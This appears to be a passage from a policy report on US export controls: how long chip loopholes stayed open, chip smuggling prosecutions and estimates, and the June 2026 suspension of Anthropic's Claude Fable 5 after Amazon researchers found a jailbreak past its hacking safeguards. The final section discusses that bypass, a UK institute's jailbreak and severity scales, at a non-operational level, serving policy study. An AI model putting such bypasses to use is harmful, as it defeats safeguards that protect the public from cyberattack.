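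BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it asked for public comments on it alongside the rule that ended A800 sales. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was partly meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres, but the government never enforced it. In January 2026, BIS attached a narrower condition to licences for chips going to China. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that recipients had to screen their customers so that prohibited parties couldn't use the chips remotely. The condition didn't cover data centres in Singapore or Malaysia that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

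A rule aimed directly at rented computing came into force on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau decides applications case by case.

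"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total covers a single data centre or a group of linked ones, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold just by splitting one service among several buildings. Nvidia's published specifications can be used to convert the threshold into a number of chips.

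| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the version | 200 to 220 |

Nvidia sells some B300s in racks of 72, and three of these racks cross the threshold. If 760 H200s each performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, they would complete just under 10^25 FLOP in a year. The largest known training runs have used well over ten times that much, so the rule leaves room for ordinary business computing and small models, but not for training a leading model at a single site.

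The number of chips falls with each generation because the newest chips excel at arithmetic on very short numbers, which raises their TPP. In the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training, 200 to 220 B300s do about a third less than 760 H200s. The threshold therefore becomes somewhat stricter as data centres replace their chips. Better training methods have the opposite effect because they let developers get more from the same amount of computing.

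Data centres that already serve companies from the restricted countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as other AI systems, so somebody will have to check what exempt customers are running.

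The market reacted within a week. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that operators in Asia started looking for American tenants. The president of the marketplace GPU Mart attributed the surge directly to the rule. By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI. AIAIAI.FYI also cites reports that Nvidia had told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. These accounts are early and come partly from people who trade in chips, but they suggest that large businesses with lenders and suppliers to satisfy will give up a rental contract well before the deadline.

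Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites are key issues for the industry to raise in comments. Cloud companies routinely connect their data centres for reliability, so an operator with small Chinese customers at many sites may exceed the limit when those sites are counted together. The firm advises such operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but the rule already applies to everyone.

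The earlier law is also disputed. Wiley Rein reads the 2009 and 2014 opinions to mean that, before November 2026, US export controls did not prevent data centres from offering remote access to customers in restricted countries. BIS takes a stricter view. In the new rule's introduction, it states that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" entities headquartered in those countries, and it calls the new control a logical extension. On a broad reading, a data centre that bought chips specifically for one Chinese tenant may have needed a licence all along. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because BIS can fine a company twice the value of a transaction, as it did in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports of chipmaking equipment.

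### Delay by procedure and delay by choice

The timeline for each route has gaps, mostly because nobody outside the companies and BIS knows when a purchase first took place or when officials understood it.

| Stage | A800 | H20 | Purchases by foreign subsidiaries | Rented computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No date; Nvidia had notice from August 26, 2022 | By November 2023 | No date | Before the chip rules; BIS opinion of 2009 |
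| First use | By November 7, 2022 | About February 1, 2024 | No date; doubt began May 13, 2025 | No date |
| Spread | No reliable total | No reliable total | Hundreds of thousands of chips, from one unnamed source | No reliable total |
| Noticing | November 2022 | By December 2023 | No date | By October 17, 2023 |
| Diagnosing | No date | No date | No date | No date |
| Deciding | By October 17, 2023 | By April 9, 2025 | By May 31, 2026 | By January 15, 2025; reversed May 13, 2025; again by November 16, 2026 |
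| Bringing into force | October 23, 2023, for Nvidia | April 9, 2025 | May 31, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
| Enforcing | Sales stopped; chips remained in use | Sales allowed again from July 2025 | Data centres could keep existing chips | Existing services have until February 17, 2027 |
| Response time | 350 days | About 14 months | At most 383 days | At least 37 months |

The Affiliates Rule doesn't fit this layout because the gap it closed is as old as the Entity List and nobody has dated its first use. BIS closed the gap in September 2025, then reopened it for fourteen months.

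The two kinds of delay can be separated by the date when the government first had both a finished rule and the power to apply it. Until then, it needs time to gather evidence, draft and consult, but any later delay is a choice, whatever the motive. By this test, the government chose all fourteen months of the Affiliates Rule's suspension, and the exchange with China makes the reason unusually clear.

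The delay in regulating rented computing had mixed causes. BIS asked for comments on October 17, 2023, and published the Diffusion Rule 456 days later. Companies then had 120 days to prepare. The remaining 553 days, almost half of the total, came after the government declined to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster describe protests at the time from industry and US allies, who disliked a licensing system that covered the whole world. The government could have kept the provisions on offshore data centres and dropped the rest, but separating them would have taken some work. Miller & Chevalier also mention heavy staff turnover at BIS and a long government shutdown. The 553 days are therefore an upper limit on the deliberate delay.

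The decision to drop the Diffusion Rule also created the doubt about foreign subsidiaries. The administration was free to drop the rule, but there is no sign that it meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy chips. BIS could have fixed the problem without a new law, consultation or any evidence beyond the text of the 2023 rule, yet the fix took more than a year. Tolomia reports that the guidance followed an anonymous paper that circulated in Washington and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". If outside criticism prompted BIS to act, most of the delay was the time it took to notice the problem or make it a priority.

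Formal procedure explains little of the delay in these cases. US export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skip the usual notice and comment period, and BIS put the rental rule on public display only three days before it took effect. The delay came earlier, at a level of government above BIS. Tom's Hardware was already describing a planned rule in August 2026, in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the final version and directed BIS to issue it, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Congress gave BIS $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year, and more staff would help it list companies faster and investigate more of them. But more staff can't shorten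 a delay that the White House has agreed to with Beijing.

Deliberately delaying a rule can still be worthwhile. American manufacturers need rare earths, and the government may have judged a year's supply to be worth more than a year of tighter ownership checks. How long a chip loophole stays open therefore depends partly on what China can offer in return for the delay. That varies with the state of trade talks and is much harder to estimate than the time needed to write a rule.

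The rental route could reopen in the same way. A data centre that misses the February 17 deadline may "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators who still need to buy American chips. BIS will decide case by case on those who apply in time, and it can approve as many licences as the administration wants.

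## Chip smuggling and sanctions evasion

When BIS ended sales of the A800 in October 2023, Chinese buyers lost their lawful supply of near-top chips, and smuggling became more attractive. US prosecutors date two large smuggling schemes to that October and November, and a third group placed its first big order the same autumn. Sending an H100 to China without a licence was illegal throughout, so there was little doubt about what the rule required. The delay came from finding the shipments and proving who was behind them.

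In a typical scheme, a front company orders the servers and signs papers naming itself or another harmless buyer as the final user. The servers go to a transit country for which the exporter needs no licence, and someone there sends them on to China. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports an October case involving $300 million of servers and false paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. According to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes), the papers in what appears to be the same case looked valid when the servers left the United States. An inspector at the port would have had little reason to stop them.

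### Three cases, from first order to charges

Operation Gatekeeper first reached court in October 2025, when Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors estimated that only about $50 million of the chips got through, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

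Hsu was one supplier to a larger network. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS agent, dates the conspiracy to at least November 2023. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, BIS made the first known seizure in February 2025, when it stopped a mislabelled shipment in Atlanta. On May 10, agents learned of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They visited two days later and saw workers putting a fake company's labels on them. BIS then detained the goods. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, on November 28, 202 days after agents learned of the chips in the warehouse.

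The smugglers did not get the detained chips during those 202 days. The intended recipients mistook an undercover agent for someone who had stolen the chips. They offered $1 million for the chips' release and sent six people to inspect them first. At least four of the six worked for Yuan's company, so waiting helped the agents identify more of the network. But Fox also alleges that Yuan's company stored a separate batch for the same Hong Kong customer, and that those chips left the country. Yuan and another defendant, Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

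The first of two cases from March 2026 is much larger and involves servers made by the US company Super Micro. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, but they allege that a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Taiwan manager and an outside broker used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. The front bought roughly $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. At least $510 million of them, a fifth of the two-year total, went to China in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, so stopping the scheme a month earlier could have made a large difference.

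The defendants allegedly prepared for audits and inspections. When Super Micro's compliance team audited the front in August 2025, the thousands of servers it found were non-working replicas. EconoTimes reports that the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, helped set up replicas again in December, just before a Commerce Department inspection. A grand jury indicted the three men on March 17, 2026 (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October, and the manager remains at large.

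In the other March case, no chips are known to have moved. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a plan that began in May 2023. That October, one of the three defendants ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. He paid over $20 million in January 2024, but the seller noticed that a Chinese company was involved and that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied on the emails. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The order fell through, as did a second one that April. Prosecutors filed complaints on March 20, 2026, almost two years after the second order.

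| Case | Scheme began | First known official action | Charges | Time before that action | Time from action to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, wider network | November 2023 | February 2025 | November 28, 2025, for Yuan | 15 months | 9 months |
| Super Micro servers | About October 2023 | By December 2025 | March 17, 2026 | At most 26 months | At least 3 months |
| Orders through Thailand | May 2023 | No date | March 20, 2026 | No date | No date; 34 months from plan to charges |

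In the Gatekeeper case, detecting the smuggling took longer than building the prosecution. The Super Micro dates suggest the same but are less certain, because BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company well before the indictment, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The Thai case had the slowest prosecution, but no chips are known to have gotten through, since two companies had refused to complete the sale. Rule-makers who want fewer chips to get through should therefore give more weight to the date of the first refused order or seized pallet than to the date of the indictment.

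Court dates matter even less for exposure, because a delay in court doesn't lead to more shipments of these servers. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, and Sun's sentencing is set for that September, nearly four years after the alleged scheme began. The delay may weaken deterrence of other smugglers. Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could reveal other smuggling routes.

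### When a front company is replaced

After BIS puts a front company on the Entity List, the buyers in China still want chips and the brokers still have their money and contacts, so they can place the next order under another name. The Thai case suggests this takes roughly two months. The first order ran into trouble in early February 2024, and a second Thai company appeared as the buyer in April.

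The formula used earlier for banned accounts gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a front lasts 18 months and takes two months to replace, the network has a working front 90% of the time. Detecting fronts in half the time would lower this only to 82%. Making replacement take nine months would lower it to 67%, even if each front still lasted 18 months. A network running several fronts at once would lose less either way.

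Registering a company takes days, but persuading a manufacturer to sell it $170 million of servers is harder. The two Thai companies failed to do so. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly succeeded because insiders at the manufacturer helped prepare false records for their colleagues. Listing only the front company would leave those insiders free to find another, but removing them would affect every front that depended on them. In the Gatekeeper case, the shared link was the Hong Kong logistics company, which could use a Houston buyer for one batch and a Virginia warehouse for the next.

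A sanctioned financial service can be replaced quickly when nothing physical has to move. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. On March 6, 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains and servers, and the United States froze more than $26 million. Within about two weeks, Garantex's customers were being served by a successor called Grinex, which had been registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. The Treasury says Garantex employees created Grinex to evade sanctions, and sanctioned it on August 14, 2025, 161 days after the seizure.

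Garantex's operators had a replacement registered before they lost the original, and a chip-smuggling network can likewise set up spare shell companies in advance. In both sanctions evasion and chip smuggling, private firms can also act sooner than prosecutors. Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets at the time of the seizure, and the server seller and chip designer stopped the Thai orders.

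Smuggling chips is slower than moving an exchange's customers from Garantex to Grinex. An exchange can credit its customers with new digital tokens on another website overnight, but a smuggler has to buy each chip from one of a few suppliers, store it and send it across borders. Each step creates records or witnesses, and the chips have serial numbers. Thousands of replicas were allegedly needed to hide that thousands of servers were missing, and surveillance cameras filmed the people setting up the replicas.

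Physical goods are also harder to recover than money. Authorities may be able to freeze funds long after a transfer if they pass through a cooperative company, but US agents can't seize a server in a Chinese data centre. Unlike money, however, chips become obsolete. A buyer that loses its supplier keeps the old hardware but falls behind as new generations come out, so closing a smuggling route late still limits what the buyer can do in later years.

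### The timing sheets

In smuggling cases the rule is already in force, so the "fix" is a seizure, a refusal to sell or an arrest. The sheet below covers Hsu's exports, the Super Micro scheme and Grinex. It leaves out the Thai orders because nobody has shown that the route ever worked.

| Stage | Hsu's exports | Super Micro servers | Grinex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No date | No date | Registered December 2024, before the seizure |
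| First use | October 2024 | No date for first shipment; scheme began about October 2023 | March 2025 |
| Spread | About $50 million of chips reached China | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China in three weeks | No reliable total |
| Noticing | By February 2025 for the wider network | By December 2025, probably earlier | No date |
| Diagnosing | No date | No date | No date |
| Deciding | No date | By March 17, 2026 | By August 14, 2025 |
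| Bringing into force | Agents detained chips in May 2025 | Arrests on March 19, 2026; no date for the earlier hold | August 14, 2025 |
| Enforcing | Exports ended by May 2025 | No date | Sanctions did not take the exchange offline |
| Response time | About 7 months | At most 29 months, if the arrests ended it | At least 5 months |

Evasion times are missing for both chip cases. The relevant rules took effect in October 2022 and November 2023, but these groups were almost certainly not the first to evade them. Epoch AI notes that analysts already saw a fairly low volume of smuggling in late 2023.

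### How many chips reached China

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found, so any estimate of total smuggling involves guesswork. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential estimate in June 2025. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those for individual cards about 400. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

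They combined this kind of evidence with press reports, multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. Their central estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chips smuggled into China is the newest full one. It uses H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a B200 counts as more than two H100s. Epoch made the estimate from both ends of the supply chain. At the export end, it added up alleged diversions and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, as CNAS had, then added chips that buyers had obtained without a reseller.

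| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | 40 |
| Epoch AI, exports only | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 9 |
| Epoch AI, resale only | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

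The combined range is narrower than either of its parts mainly because Epoch averaged random draws from the two models. This is reasonable if the models' errors are unrelated, since a high guess in one will often be offset by a low guess in the other. If both are wrong in the same direction, the range should be wider. Epoch's figures are also close to those of CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, but this agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would provide, because Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

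The export estimate depends heavily on two companies. Alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, including 141,000 from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Megaspeed figure comes from press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites showed about 86,000. The missing chips may be in China, but they may instead be in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

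The share of smuggling that is detected is even more uncertain. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80%. If investigators had found 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 2 million at 10%. More court cases will narrow the range only if they also show how much smuggling investigators had missed.

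Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on sellers or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the value per unit of computing in the Super Micro case, $3 billion would correspond to about 170,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone, a quarter of Epoch's central estimate for all smuggling. Part of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because countries classify goods and record transit trade differently. The method would also miss chips that smugglers declared as something else, as the Gatekeeper network allegedly did when shipping chips out of the United States.

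Epoch's comparison implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about 35% of China's total at the central estimate, with a range of 19% to 57%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a larger total of about 2.7 million, including estimated access to Western cloud services. This would lower the central share to 24%. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated 2.8 million from the work China's AI industry does rather than from its chips, but admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match may be a coincidence.

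Even by the low estimate, smuggling is a substantial source of computing power for China. The evidence doesn't show whether it is a useful supplement or the largest source, and the answer affects how much a faster response could achieve. Epoch's smuggling estimates count only hardware physically moved into China, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that their foreign subsidiaries buy for use outside China.

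### What would show that enforcement works

Chip prices in China are a better indicator than arrest counts of whether enforcement is reducing smuggling. If enforcement makes smuggling riskier or harder, sellers there should charge more relative to the price of the same chip elsewhere. Arrest counts can't show whether enforcement is working, because arrests also rise when there are more smugglers to catch.

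Epoch estimates that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This puts a rough limit on how much smugglers expect to lose to seizures. Suppose a smuggler pays *C* for each server, loses a share *s* of them and sells the rest at price *P*. To break even, the smuggler needs

(1 − *s*)*P* = *C*, or *s* = 1 − *C*/*P*.

A smuggler can lose a third of the servers and still break even if *P* is 1.5 times *C*, or half of them if *P* is twice *C*. Smugglers must expect to lose less than that, since the markup also has to cover brokers, freight, profit and the risk of prison. Buyers were evidently willing to pay the markup, so in Kane's terms, enforcement had raised *A*, the cost of evasion, but not by enough to stop the trade.

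A price rise alone could reflect either enforcement or higher demand. Enforcement is the likelier explanation when volume falls as prices rise, but in 2025 volume rose. Epoch's central estimate went from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to more powerful chips and partly because the United States restricted the H20 that April. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in about the three months after the restriction. Most of the prosecutions came later, so these figures can't show whether prosecution reduced smuggling.

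Legal sales complicate the test too. On December 8, 2025, the day prosecutors announced the Gatekeeper charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A buyer with a lawful source has less reason to pay a smuggler, so a fall in both price and volume could reflect the new policy instead of the arrests. Comparing chips that remain banned, such as the B200, with those now eligible for a licence would help separate the two effects.

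BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries provides another chance to measure displacement. If it reduces smuggling, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records should shrink without similar gaps opening elsewhere. If the gap moves to a country the requirement doesn't cover, the smugglers have changed routes. Prices in China would then show how much the change cost them, although the comparison will be harder for the B300 because the new rule on rented computing put thousands of those chips up for resale in the same month.

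## Acting within days: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government took months or years to close the chip loopholes, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models within four days of their release. At that point, no one had agreed on how to judge how serious the jailbreak that prompted the order was.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations doing defensive security work. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier.

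Within two days, people were publicly claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5, but the order followed a private report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found a way past the model's hacking safeguards and had told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about another subject with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

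Accounts of June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

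The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't have to. The government therefore skipped getting other agencies to agree, the stage that took longest in Kane's banking cases. It had the same tool during the roughly fourteen months that it let Nvidia sell the H20.

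### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a German engineer on a work visa in California as well as to a customer in Berlin, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could be sure of complying only by suspending both models for everyone.

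Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so abroad the order mainly affected allies. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and receive answers but never get the weights, and that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, but the essay notes that BIS doesn't count potential access to a technology as releasing it. Another company challenged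 the order in court on June 23. Anthropic obeyed without waiting for a ruling, so the legal doubts didn't delay the government, though they could if the next company refuses.

### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This worry predated Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before the release. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to its earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company, apparently SK Telecom, says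 the suspicion is baseless.

The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. That would be a strong reason to act within hours, but the report relied on unnamed sources, and their evidence was unclear. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

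Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

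Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong interest in downplaying the problem, but many outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that it took a valuable tool from defenders while Chinese models were improving.

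Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the software flaws described in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what the same bypass could have found in other software. According to Anthropic documentation cited in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic's view of the bypass used in Amazon's report, and the case for an emergency depends on intelligence that the government hasn't released.

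A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was also a poor reason to suspend Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards. Only the fear of diversion to foreign militaries could justify that part of the order.

### The repair and the return

Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16. On June 26, the government let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could name its users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

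In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to stop Fable 5 from identifying software vulnerabilities in response to prompts that had got past its safeguards, the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would weaken the model for defenders, who have to find flaws before they can repair them. Anthropic did block the technique, but made the model somewhat less useful to defenders. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws, so if that finding is right, the classifier does little to hinder attackers.

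Anthropic also agreed to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It promised staff and computing power for joint research, and early access to future models. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

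| Stage | Government's order | Anthropic's new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | June 9–11, by Amazon's researchers | June 9–11, by Amazon's researchers |
| First use | June 9–11, in testing | June 9–11, in testing |
| Spread | No confirmed use by attackers | No confirmed use by attackers |
| Noticing | June 11 | By June 12 |
| Diagnosing | No date | By June 30 |
| Deciding | June 12 | No date |
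| Bringing into force | 5:21 p.m. on June 12 | July 1, when access returned |
| Enforcing | 9:59 p.m. on June 12 | Blocks the technique over 99% of the time |
| Response time | Less than 4 days | At most 22 days, had Fable 5 stayed online |

The order therefore closed the bypass about 18 days earlier than the classifier alone would have, assuming Anthropic would have taken as long to build the classifier without the order. But it also left the public without Fable 5 for those 18 days and the trusted defenders without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

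### False alarms and missed dangers

An official who receives a report like Amazon's may suspend a model whose bypass is harmless or leave a dangerous bypass open. Suppose a suspension costs users $20 million a day in lost work and weaker defences, while a dangerous bypass causes $200 million of damage a day. If *p* is the chance that the bypass is dangerous, suspending the model is cheaper when

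*p* × 200 > 20,

which means whenever *p* is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 20% should suspend the model, although four out of five such alarms would be false.

Suppose that testers can spend a day checking how much the bypass helps an attacker, and that their verdict is right 90% of the time whether the bypass is dangerous or harmless. If they judge it harmless, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 2.7%, and the official should restore access. If they judge it dangerous, the chance rises to 69%, and the model should stay offline until the company has repaired it. If the repair takes 18 days, the expected losses are as follows.

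| Policy | Expected cost over 18 days |
|---|---|
| Leave the model running | $720 million |
| Suspend it throughout | $360 million |
| Test for a day with the model running, then decide | $196 million |
| Suspend it for a day while testing, then decide | $176 million |

Suspending the model during the test saves $20 million compared with leaving it on. Testing saves $184 million compared with an 18-day suspension, so a fast shutdown is much easier to defend if the government can also reverse it quickly. If the official had initially put the chance of danger at 5%, leaving the model running during the test would have been cheaper.

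These sums assume that a suspension prevents all the damage. If attackers could do 95% of it with other models, suspending this one would prevent only $10 million of damage a day at a cost of $20 million, which wouldn't be worthwhile even if the bypass were certainly dangerous. GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout June, so the comparison with other models mattered a great deal to the decision. Anthropic said it had made a version of that comparison by the evening of June 12. The government had good reason not to rely on the company's word, but its own testers could have repeated the comparison.

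### Grading a jailbreak's severity

When the order went out, companies and officials had no shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic objected that if any narrow bypass justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. CNAS, which criticised the government for having no standing process, had proposed its own criteria on June 26.

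| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it last through long, autonomous tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |

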